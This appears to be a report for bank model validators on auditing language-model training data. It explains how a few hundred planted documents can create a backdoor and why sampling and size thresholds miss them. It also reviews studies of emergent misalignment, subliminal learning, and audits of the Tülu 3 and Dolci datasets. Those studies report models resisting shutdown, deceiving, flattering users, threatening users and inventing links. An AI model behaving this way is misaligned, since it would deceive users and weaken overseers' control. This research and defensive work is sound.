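A training document can affect a model's behavior far out of proportion to its length. Banks, however, are used to setting priorities by size. Under BCBS 239, for example, a bank's risk totals should include all material exposures but can leave out trivial ones. This is reasonable for a sum, because if a bank with a €75 million exposure overlooks a balance of €7,500, its total is wrong by 0.01%, whoever the borrower is.

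A lower threshold would not solve the problem. To catch the planted documents as a group, a reviewer would have to examine anything that makes up as little as 0.00016% of the corpus, and a corpus can contain more than 600,000 pieces of that size. The threshold would also have to keep falling as corpora grew. The reviewer would also need to know which documents belonged together, since 250 pages from 250 websites would look unrelated.

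Random sampling fails for the same reason it failed with LAION-5B. If 250 of a billion documents are planted, a sample of 10,000 has about a 0.25% chance of containing one. A reviewer who found one might not see its significance.

Ordinary outcomes analysis would probably miss a backdoor too. A bank could test its complaint sorter on thousands of real complaints and find nothing wrong, because none of them contained the trigger. The test would give a good estimate of the sorter's accuracy on normal complaints, but it would not show what happens when someone who knows the trigger chooses to use it.

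A bank can also judge a payment's importance by its consequences, so it would not ignore a small payment to a sanctioned company. To do the same with training data, a reviewer has to know in advance which kinds of text are dangerous. That is feasible for a known subject, such as the risky biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, but much harder for an arbitrary phrase that an attacker chose.

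### Most small shares have little effect

The 250 documents all taught the same unusual association, and 100 such documents had no measurable effect, so the result does not show that any 250 documents can change a model. Tice and colleagues' experiment used about 13,000 times as much text, 5.5 billion tokens about misbehaving AI, but before post-training it made no difference in situations the text did not cover. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of preference data by Rando and Tramèr, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked across all kinds of requests.

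Shares are also a sensible measure of harm to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted data with matching clean ones. They fitted the increase in perplexity on ordinary text with a power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C·εᵃ

Here ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth if a were 1, and to a hundredth if a were 2. A composition table can therefore help a reviewer judge whether some spam or badly scanned text will make a model worse overall. Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger corrupted shares than backdoor studies do, and they did not measure hidden faults.

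Later training can also remove much of the effect of planted text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included a small amount of text favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favored company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both models had the same ordinary fine-tuning, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%.

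In that experiment, fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that the fault they studied was stronger in larger models even after post-training. The difference may come from what the planted text taught. A preference between companies affects answers to ordinary questions, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations might change it. Those conversations would rarely include the conditions that trigger a backdoor, so they would be less likely to remove one. This explanation is uncertain because the two teams also used different models and training data.

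### Controlling where text comes from

A developer can reduce the risk without reading the documents, by controlling which sources enter the corpus and who can write to them. Ordinary filtering already reduces it somewhat. Graf and colleagues estimated that text someone tried to plant on a random web page would have about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training corpus, because most pages would not accept the text and standard filters for language and quality would drop most of the rest. They simulated one developer's filters, so the chance could be quite different elsewhere. An attacker can also improve the odds by trying many pages.

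A backdoor seems to need a minimum number of planted documents, so even an imperfect control can prevent a backdoor. If a new filter removes 90% of planted documents, an attacker who would have gotten 250 into the corpus gets about 25 in, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. To get 250 through, the attacker would have to plant ten times as many, which is easier to notice.

Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates so that developers can treat recent additions with more suspicion. Both measures depend on the lineage records described earlier, especially page addresses and download times. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley responded to the 250-document result by arguing that organizations have worked on bias audits and model transparency but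 largely neglected the underlying data supply. For a bank buying a model, a vendor's answer about who can add text to its sources would be more useful than more precise figures in the composition table.

Provenance controls that exclude pages open to the public also exclude much of the web's ordinary conversation. They also do not cover text that a model reads after training. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes malicious instructions in that text as often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf. A source that restricts who can contribute can still be wrong. TechSpot points out that even PubMed, a curated database of medical research, includes papers recommending treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

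## Fine-tuning datasets whose effects their readers did not foresee

Nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus, but many fine-tuning datasets are small enough to read in full. At two minutes per example, 150 examples take five hours and 6,000 take 200 hours. Reading the data therefore has the best chance of replacing a review of model assumptions when the dataset is this small. But even careful readers have often failed to predict the side effects of small datasets, meaning changes in behavior outside the domain the data were meant to teach.

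### Insecure code and general misconduct

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a response that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code on new coding tasks more than 80% of the time, as anyone who had read the data would expect.

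The model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. Its answers sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, illegal advice or praise for the Nazis. Betley and colleagues, who call this emergent misalignment, asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. About 20% were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same training, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

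In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. Both datasets consist entirely of flawed code, so a record of their composition by type of content would look the same. But the responses in the original dataset imply that the assistant secretly harms the user, while those in the control imply that it does as the user asks. The researchers therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content.

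The insecure-code model still refused most openly harmful requests, so an ordinary test of refusals would have made it look safe. It also gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code, which resembled its training data, so a tester who asked only plain questions would have underestimated the misalignment.

Adding good examples is not a reliable cure either. An OpenAI team found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared, but a smaller share of bad data can produce a fault that appears only in certain contexts. Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, described one such case to Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His team trained a model on recipes that were normal except for some seafood dishes with a harmful ingredient. When they asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing,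 but when they asked about doing so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

### Bird names and biographical facts

The insecure code and the recipes contained something bad, but later experiments used data with nothing harmful in it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which researchers trained a model on outdated names for birds, and the model began to behave as if it were in the 19th century. A reader of the data would notice that the names were old, but would probably expect the model only to use old bird names.

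Evans's team calls this weird generalization. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes another example, a dataset that pairs numbers with places. The answer for 91, for instance, is Danzig, the former German name of Gdańsk in Poland. The data contain no nationalist text, but a model trained on them brings up German nationalism and the Nazi era without being asked.

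In one case, the team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical answers, such as a favorite composer, that all fit Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. Each answer also fits many other people, so checking the examples one at a time gives no reason to remove any of them. Together, the answers narrow down who the person could be much further. If each answer fits a third of all people and the answers are independent, 21 of them fit only about one person in 10 billion.

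Evans acknowledged to Qureshi that a person who read the list might guess whom it described. But the team got similar results with early US presidents, about whom the web has much less text. A language model may recognize someone too obscure for a reviewer to identify.

A reviewer might try to predict the effect of fine-tuning without running it, by putting the training examples in the model's prompt. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that this works for some personas but not for the bird names or the German cities, so a reviewer who relied on it would have approved both of those datasets.

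### A preference hidden in numbers

Readers have even fewer clues in subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from data that have no meaningful connection to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not purely numerical, then fine-tuned a student model, a second copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without that instruction did not have this effect.

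The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They also filtered out 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. About 10% of the student's answers were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, about 8% of the student's answers were misaligned, even though the researchers had removed every wrong answer and any sign of misconduct.

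Students generally acquired the teacher's preference only if both came from the same base model. The exception was transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same initial parameters.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount t. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt, where J is a matrix showing how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by s = ηJᵀJt, where η is a small positive number. Multiplying the two changes gives:

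s · t = η|Jt|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and except in rare cases it moves at least partly in the same direction. This is true whether the inputs are about owls or only numbers. If the student starts with different parameters, its outputs no longer differ from the teacher's by Jt, so the argument fails. The theorem fits the experiments, although it covers only a single small step and real fine-tuning takes many.

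The same file of numbers can change one model and leave another unaffected, so reading the numbers more carefully would not help a reviewer. The reviewer needs to know which model wrote the file, what training or instructions that model had received, and whether that model shares a base with the one under review.

### The dispute over explanations

Evans's preferred explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. Pretraining text contains few characters that would sabotage code but are otherwise kind, and more that are malicious in general. Suppose a generally malicious character is 100 times as probable as one that only sabotages code before fine-tuning, and both would write the same insecure code. Training on that code favors neither over the other, so the generally malicious character remains 100 times as probable. If users requested the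 flaws, a helpful assistant would also have written the code, so the character does not need to change.

Some evidence from inside the models supports this account. OpenAI researchers identified a pattern of activity in one model that they associated with a toxic persona. Training the model on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which was then active in conversations unrelated to code. Some of the model's written reasoning included a statement that it had to adopt a "bad boy persona".

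Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalization and that talk of personas obscures this. Before fine-tuning a model, they averaged its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) for the training prompts. They then measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from this average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ranking.

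They also changed the form of the training data while keeping its meaning, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In another test, they looked for directions in models' activations associated with misalignment. Removing the direction found in a model trained on bad medical advice cut that model's misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction found in a model trained on insecure code, the medical-advice model's misaligned answers rose to 15.3%. If both datasets had produced the same evil persona, removing either direction should have reduced misaligned answers.

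This is good evidence against one universal persona, but it is consistent with a change of character that is strongest in contexts like the training data. The correlation is also less useful to a reviewer than it sounds. Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the network layer where it was highest, so forecasts for single prompts would be worse. More importantly, distance predicts which questions a harmful dataset will affect most, but it can be calculated for a harmless dataset too, so the reviewer still has to find out whether the dataset is harmful.

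According to slides by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, activations before fine-tuning explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in alignment scores afterward. Someone who can measure a model's internal activity can therefore partly predict effects on alignment that would surprise someone who only reads the data.

Two further papers question how well researchers have measured the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because those examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the model could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in what they do wrong. A reviewer who correctly forecast the overall rate might still not know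 whether to expect deception or dangerous advice.

### Twenty-one researchers and 6,575 datasets

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets like these, so they could not measure how often readers mispredict their effects. Ye, Steinhardt and their colleagues at the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, have now published 6,575, each with about 150 prompts and responses. They found the datasets by automated search and checked that training a small model on each one increased one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or speaking as if from the 19th century. One dataset consists of answers to everyday questions, but a model trained on it responds to criticism by apologizing repeatedly.

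The team then asked machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets, eight for each behavior. For each dataset, a participant saw ten examples, could open all 150, and chose one of the eight behaviors. Four of the 25 participants failed an attention check, which left 21 people and 168 predictions.

After the study, the team found that many datasets increased several of the behaviors. They therefore counted an answer as correct if it named any behavior the dataset induced, which raised the score for random guessing to 50%. The table also shows the results under the original rule, which counted only the behavior the search had targeted. The last row gives the score for choosing "resisting shutdown" every time.

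| Who or what made the choice | Named any induced behavior | Named the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Always "resisting shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance, and on the first measure they would have done better by answering "resisting shutdown" every time. The model named the intended behavior 57% of the time, well over four times the rate for guessing. This is a fairer measure of its skill than its 86% on the first measure, much of which came from "resisting shutdown", the answer it gave in most of its other correct choices. The model evidently found clues in the data that most of the researchers missed.

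The human result might understate what a careful reviewer could do. Participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction and looked beyond the first ten examples in 35% of cases. A validator with five hours to read all 150 examples might do better. But participants knew that each dataset had a side effect and chose from a list of eight, and a validator would have neither advantage. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues also tested language models without the list. Even with four guesses per dataset, the model completely missed the intended behavior for 19% of the datasets.

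If a side effect comes from the data, it should appear in other models too. The team trained five more models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the behavior increased significantly in all five. Predicting side effects from the data is therefore a reasonable goal for most of the collection, unlike in the owl experiment, where the result depended on a shared base model. But while the effect carried over to all five models for 84% of the datasets where language models had predicted it, it did so for only 53% of the most surprising datasets, where all three language models had failed to predict it.

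These results do not show how often ordinary fine-tuning data have side effects. The search selected datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so a reader would presumably predict the effects of a typical dataset more accurately. All the data are synthetic, the models are small by current standards, and the tests cover only single replies. Many of the increases are modest. Anthropic linked dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset on business skills, so the problem does occur in commercial training, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

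Some of the effects also disappeared when the team trained the same model on the same data again, which limits how well anyone can predict them from the data. If a side effect appears in 80% of training runs, even someone who knows that rate will be wrong for a fifth of the runs. If a vendor tests one run and doesn't find the effect, it could still appear in the next.

### Forecasts from a model's activations

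Persona vectors are one way to look for an effect before training. Researchers run a model once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be kind, then subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first to get a direction associated with the trait. Adding this direction to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. A reviewer can also check whether processing the training data moves the activations in that direction. This requires access to the model's internals and a trait to look for, and a reviewer looking for "evil" would not have thought to check for traits associated with the 19th century.

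Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, start from the dataset instead of a trait. Their task, which they call Data2Behavior, is to predict unintended behavior without training. They run the untrained model on the dataset and average its activations, giving a summary h. Then they ask the model test questions while adding a multiple of this summary to its normal activations a:

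a′ = a + αh

The scaling factor α sets how strongly the summary affects the answers. If the model now names pandas as its favorite animal more often, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, on four datasets that people and language models had screened and found unrelated to the preferences in question.

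| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction, but it would have led a reviewer to expect a mild bias, and the model came to name Reagan almost every time. The fourth predicts a rise in a preference that nearly vanished. The forecasts were wrong by about 41 percentage points on average, compared with 46 for predicting no change. Guessing that all four preferences would rise would also have got three directions right.

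Even these figures are probably too favorable, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α up to 8 and reported the best result. Someone making a real forecast couldn't choose α this way, because they wouldn't yet have an outcome to compare with. Changing α can also turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. With a summary of 32 examples from the Reagan dataset, the forecast was 21.4% with α at 2 and 3.2% with α at 3.

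The method did no better at separating safe from unsafe data. It predicted that insecure code would raise the model's rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 44.9%, and the actual rate was 45.4%. But it predicted almost the same rise for secure code, which raised the rate even more, to 47.9%. The tests show that a dataset's average activations carry some information about side effects, but not enough for a reviewer to approve or reject it.

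### Forecasts from reading the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase one kind of failure, such as flattery or deception, and by more than harmless training would. To get the answers, the team fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions on each kind of failure.

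Forecasters were judged partly by a ranking score, the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading language models that simply read 100 examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

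The team's own forecaster scored 0.80 by splitting the judgment into parts. One language model searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and reports any patterns that could corrupt a model. Another rates how consistently those patterns push toward the failure in question. A logistic regression then combines four numbers into a probability: that rating, the highest such rating for any of the 16 failures (a measure of how broadly harmful the data are), how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments, and how often the model already showed it.

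A validator could review this forecaster much like a scorecard, because it has few inputs and its weights are visible. Chen and colleagues also tested it on stronger models than they had used to fit it, and on different datasets. It relied almost entirely on one of the two ratings of the data, broad harm, which suggests that a reader should look first for signs of a generally bad character and worry less about matching each example to a specific failure.

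The forecaster is still not accurate enough to use alone. The failure appeared in about 22% of the test cases, and the forecaster was right about 70% of the time when the team balanced the two outcomes. If it is equally accurate on both outcomes, then among 100 cases it would catch 15 of the 22 failures, miss the other 7, and raise 24 false alarms, so about three in five of its warnings would be wrong.

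The team also used the forecaster to choose which examples to remove from a set of ordinary conversations that had passed a moderation filter. Models trained on the remaining examples usually gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer, more realistic conversations. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also found, in October 2026, that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

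All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning, and it covers only failures that the researchers had named in advance. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), a study of how training on one trait changes others, says that nobody yet knows how well an ideal forecaster could do, so it is unclear how much forecasts could improve.

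For small datasets, a reviewer with access to the model may not need a forecast. Wang and colleagues took 42 minutes on one chip to fine-tune Qwen3-14B on the panda data, and about seven and a half minutes to make their prediction. At $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning cost $1.40 and the prediction 25 cents. The reviewer could afford to repeat the training several times to check whether an effect is stable, but would still have to decide what to ask the trained model. For example, tests that did not mention the sea would have missed the effect of training on poisoned seafood recipes.

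## Tülu 3 and Dolci: auditing fine-tuning and preference data

Auditors can decide what to ask a fine-tuned model by looking for suspicious patterns in its training data. Researchers have tried this on two open datasets from Ai2 for fine-tuning and preference training. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released one along with the models they trained on it. Ettinger and colleagues made the other, Dolci, for the Olmo 3 models.

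### The case for reviewing this data first

Tülu 3 has 939,344 fine-tuning examples. It also has 271,409 preference pairs for its 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for its 70-billion-parameter model. Dolci has about 260,000 preference pairs. At two minutes each, one person would need about 16 working years to read Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples and a little over four to read Dolci's pairs. A large team could read either set, whereas Olmo 3's pretraining text would take one person about 150,000 working years. Fine-tuning and preference data are also worth reviewing because AI companies have traced faults in released products to this stage of training.

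Each part of the data has a stated purpose. Lambert and colleagues combined 19 fine-tuning datasets and grouped them by the skill each was meant to teach.

| Purpose | Examples | Share | One of the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% | NuminaMath, problems with worked solutions |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% | Evol CodeAlpaca, programming tasks |
| General conversation | 116,872 | 12% | WildChat, real conversations with a chatbot |
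| Safety and declining requests | 110,983 | 12% | CoCoNot, requests that a model should refuse or correct |
| Knowledge | 104,982 | 11% | FLAN, a collection of older language tasks |
| Other languages | 100,000 | 11% | Aya, prompts in many languages |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3% | Synthetic prompts with rules such as "exactly 3 paragraphs" |

A reviewer can compare each dataset with its purpose, which nobody can do for a web page in a pretraining corpus. But the purpose only partly explains why a dataset was included, because Lambert and colleagues tried many mixtures of preference data and kept the ones with the best average test scores. As a result, the 8-billion-parameter model got 19,890 preference pairs about precise instructions that the 70-billion-parameter model did not.

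Preference data also let a reviewer see which response training will favor in each pair, though the reason for the choice is harder to see. For Tülu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team averaged the four ratings, took the top response as the preferred one, and picked a lower-rated response at random as the rejected one. If one response in a pair got 5, 5, 3 and 3, and the other got 3, 3, 4 and 4, the first would be preferred because it averages 4.0 and the other 3.5. The pair would then teach the model to favor the less honest response.

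Dolci's preference pairs draw on delta learning, a method that typically treats a stronger model's response as better than a weaker model's, without anyone necessarily comparing the two responses.

### Links that nobody meant to teach

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers assemble a dataset from parts that each teach one behavior. The examples in each part show the model when to use the behavior but rarely when not to. If they also share an incidental feature, such as formal wording, the model may learn to use the behavior in response to that feature instead.

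Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 has a fault of this kind. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it answers that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. Its answer contains the right sum, so something in the wording must trigger the denial. Murray and colleagues tried 60 versions of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku always denied the sum when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never did when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Anthropic has not published Haiku's training data, so the team could not trace this fault, but they could trace similar ones in the Tülu 3 models.

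SURF, one of two programs written for this work, finds faults by testing a model, without access to its training data. A person first describes a type of fault, such as contradicting users who are right. SURF has a long list of prompt features, such as a topic or a tone, which a language model extracted from Tülu 3's prompts. In each round, SURF combines up to five features at a time and has a language model write prompts that fit them, usually 360 in all. Another language model scores the tested model's answers from 0 to 100 for how clearly they show the fault. The features behind the highest scores get more weight in the next round, and the search usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds.

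The team kept 75 prompts for each combination of model and fault. Of the prompts meant to provoke wrongful contradiction, 85% succeeded with Tülu 3, 52% with Haiku 4.5, 23% with GPT-5.1 and 9% with Claude Opus 4.5. Ordinary users would see these faults much less often, because SURF searches for the worst cases. The failures in Claude models also became much rarer when the team added Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. A bank should therefore test a model with the bank's own system prompt.

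The other program, TURF, traces a fault to the fine-tuning data in five steps:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, about 19 million in total for Tülu 3.
2. TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together.
3. Given a faulty answer, one language model describes it without knowing what is wrong, and another picks the descriptions that best account for the fault.
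4. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts which groups of prompts they belong to.
5. It compares the counts with the user's prompt. The feature of that prompt with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

For example, Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal language. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 came from prompts with very formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

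Another fault lowered the model's test scores. NuminaMath makes up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of its responses use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the library's output. When the team added LaTeX to ordinary math problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and got fewer answers right. A reviewer who saw only that 36% of the data covers mathematics would have had no reason to expect LaTeX to affect accuracy.

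Another fault is that the model sometimes claims Ai2 made other companies' models. TURF traced this to about 220 prompts, or 0.02% of the total, that teach the model that Ai2 made it.

### Removing or balancing the examples

A high count in TURF shows only that a feature and a behavior occur together in the data. To test whether the examples cause the fault, Murray and colleagues changed them and trained new models.

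CoCoNot includes about 250 questions that falsely assume someone invented something, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The correct response is that he didn't. After training on these, Tülu 3 also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. If the data contain 250 denials in this format and no confirmations, the model can learn to answer every such question with a denial, without using any information about inventors. If 250 confirmations were added, a denial would be correct only half the time, and the model would have to use information about inventors to do better.

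The experiments fit this explanation. The team varied the number of denials and added different numbers of invention questions based on true facts, with correct answers. The models were less likely to reject true facts when they were trained on fewer denials or more confirmations. They still rejected over 90% of the false claims in every case, so the repair preserved the behavior CoCoNot was meant to teach. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced wrongful denials, so a reviewer can't fully judge the 250 questions without considering the data around them.

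A harmless habit provided a cleaner test. Over 100,000 examples in Tülu 3's data present a math problem in two numbered parts, and 93% of responses to such problems include "I hope it is correct". The model picked up the phrase, but models that the team trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it, so the habit did not come from pretraining.

These experiments changed only the fine-tuning data. Tülu 3 also went through preference training and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Those stages strengthened some of the unintended links and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. Murray and colleagues found no rule that predicted which would happen.

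### Comparing preferred and rejected responses

Preference data allow a more direct search for unwanted lessons, because each pair already contains two responses to compare. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used these comparisons to look for problems in Dolci's preference data before training on them. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example responses. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of about 65,000. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as bold text or an apology.

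Their main method works as follows:

1. Run the model over both responses in each of 259,842 pairs and record how often each feature is active.
2. Combine features that tend to be active together. This produced 814 groups.
3. Sort the pairs by what their responses are about, ignoring which response the label favors.
4. For each topic and feature group, measure how much more the features appear in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and subtract the same measure for all other topics.
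5. Apply a statistical test to the difference, and drop it if it changes direction between two halves of the data.
6. Have a language model describe the features, and show the largest differences to a person, with example pairs.

The score for one pair is the number of features in the group that appear only in the preferred response, minus the number that appear only in the rejected one, divided by the size of the group. For example, if a group of ten features represents refusal, and one appears only in the preferred response and six only in the rejected one, the score is −0.5. If the average score is −0.3 for pairs about weapons and −0.1 for all other pairs, the difference is −0.2, so the labels discourage refusal more strongly for weapons than elsewhere. Comparing with the other pairs matters because preferred responses may be longer, which would raise the scores for many features on every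 topic.

To check these predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on the pairs and compared its new responses with its old ones. The predicted differences accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed. A second method, which starts from a type of prompt and looks for effects on the responses, accounted for 58%. Many of its prompt types each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. These predictions were much better than researchers' forecasts from reading small fine-tuning datasets. But the check used prompts from Dolci itself, so it would probably miss side effects on unrelated subjects, like those of the outdated bird names.

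### What the audit found in Dolci

The most serious finding was that some of Dolci's preferred responses comply with unsafe requests. After preference training, the model was easier to trick into giving harmful help. The same happened in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. All four models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of the change was an improvement.

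A developer could find this decline by running the same safety tests before and after preference training, without looking at the data. Lambert and colleagues had already reported such a decline for Tülu 3. Its average safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 94.4 to 89.0 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The audit of Dolci adds the likely reason for the decline and a list of preference pairs that the developer can change.

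The audit also found problems that ordinary tests might not cover. Some preference pairs rewarded the model for flattering users who proposed speculative physics theories. Others rewarded it for writing fan fiction on questionable themes, recognizing which benchmark a question came from, or adding links to answers on sensitive subjects. All four behaviors increased after training, and nearly all the links the team inspected were invented. A bank whose chatbot talks to customers in financial distress would want to know about the invented links.

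### How well the corrections worked

Bhalla and colleagues first tested four corrections on traits they had planted themselves: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of bringing up goblins. To plant the traits, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts and created new pairs for 5% of the preference prompts, about 13,000 pairs. This was enough to teach every trait. The model trained to bring up goblins mentioned them in half its answers to a standard set of test questions.

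All four corrections reduced the planted traits, though filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words. The researchers knew which traits they had planted and used separate examples of them to build the corrections, so the experiment did not test whether an auditor would have noticed the traits.

They then applied the corrections to problems that Dolci already had.

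| Correction | What changes during training | Effect on excessive formatting | Effect on refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The developer drops examples or tokens that show the behavior | Among the best when dropping tokens | Could block the bad lesson but not strengthen refusal |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt asks for the behavior, so the model need not learn to show it unasked | Less consistent | No consistent improvement |
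| Activation steering | The program pushes activations toward the behavior, which leaves less for training to change | Less consistent | Worked only after a redesign |
| Reward shaping | The program subtracts a penalty for the behavior from the training score | Among the best | Most consistent across the four models |

In reward shaping, the developer replaces the score r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly a response shows the behavior and λ sets the size of the penalty. A negative λ turns the penalty into a bonus, so the developer can also strengthen a behavior that the pairs barely teach. The other corrections were weaker partly because most can only cancel what is in the data.

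Corrections often affected more than their target. When the team tried to reduce only bold text, the model also used fewer tables and emojis. The extra changes may be welcome for formatting, but a bank trying to cut unnecessary warnings from its chatbot's answers would not want to lose the necessary ones.

The four rarer behaviors were the hardest to correct. The best correction for each reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Even after the team filtered out the questionable fan fiction, preference training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. The team found a much larger set of similar stories in the earlier fine-tuning data and suspects that training on other fiction brought the behavior back. A reviewer who looked only at the filtered preference pairs would have missed those earlier stories.

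### What people reward when they compare responses

Models made most of the choices in Tülu 3 and Dolci, but people's choices contain unwanted preferences too. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) analyzed seven preference datasets, most of them with human labels. It excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, to focus on taste and judgment.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but trained them on differences in meaning between the two responses in a pair. Each dataset got just 32 features, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model named each feature, another used the name to label new pairs, and the team discarded names that didn't match the feature. They then fitted a logistic regression for each feature:

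log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·z + c·d

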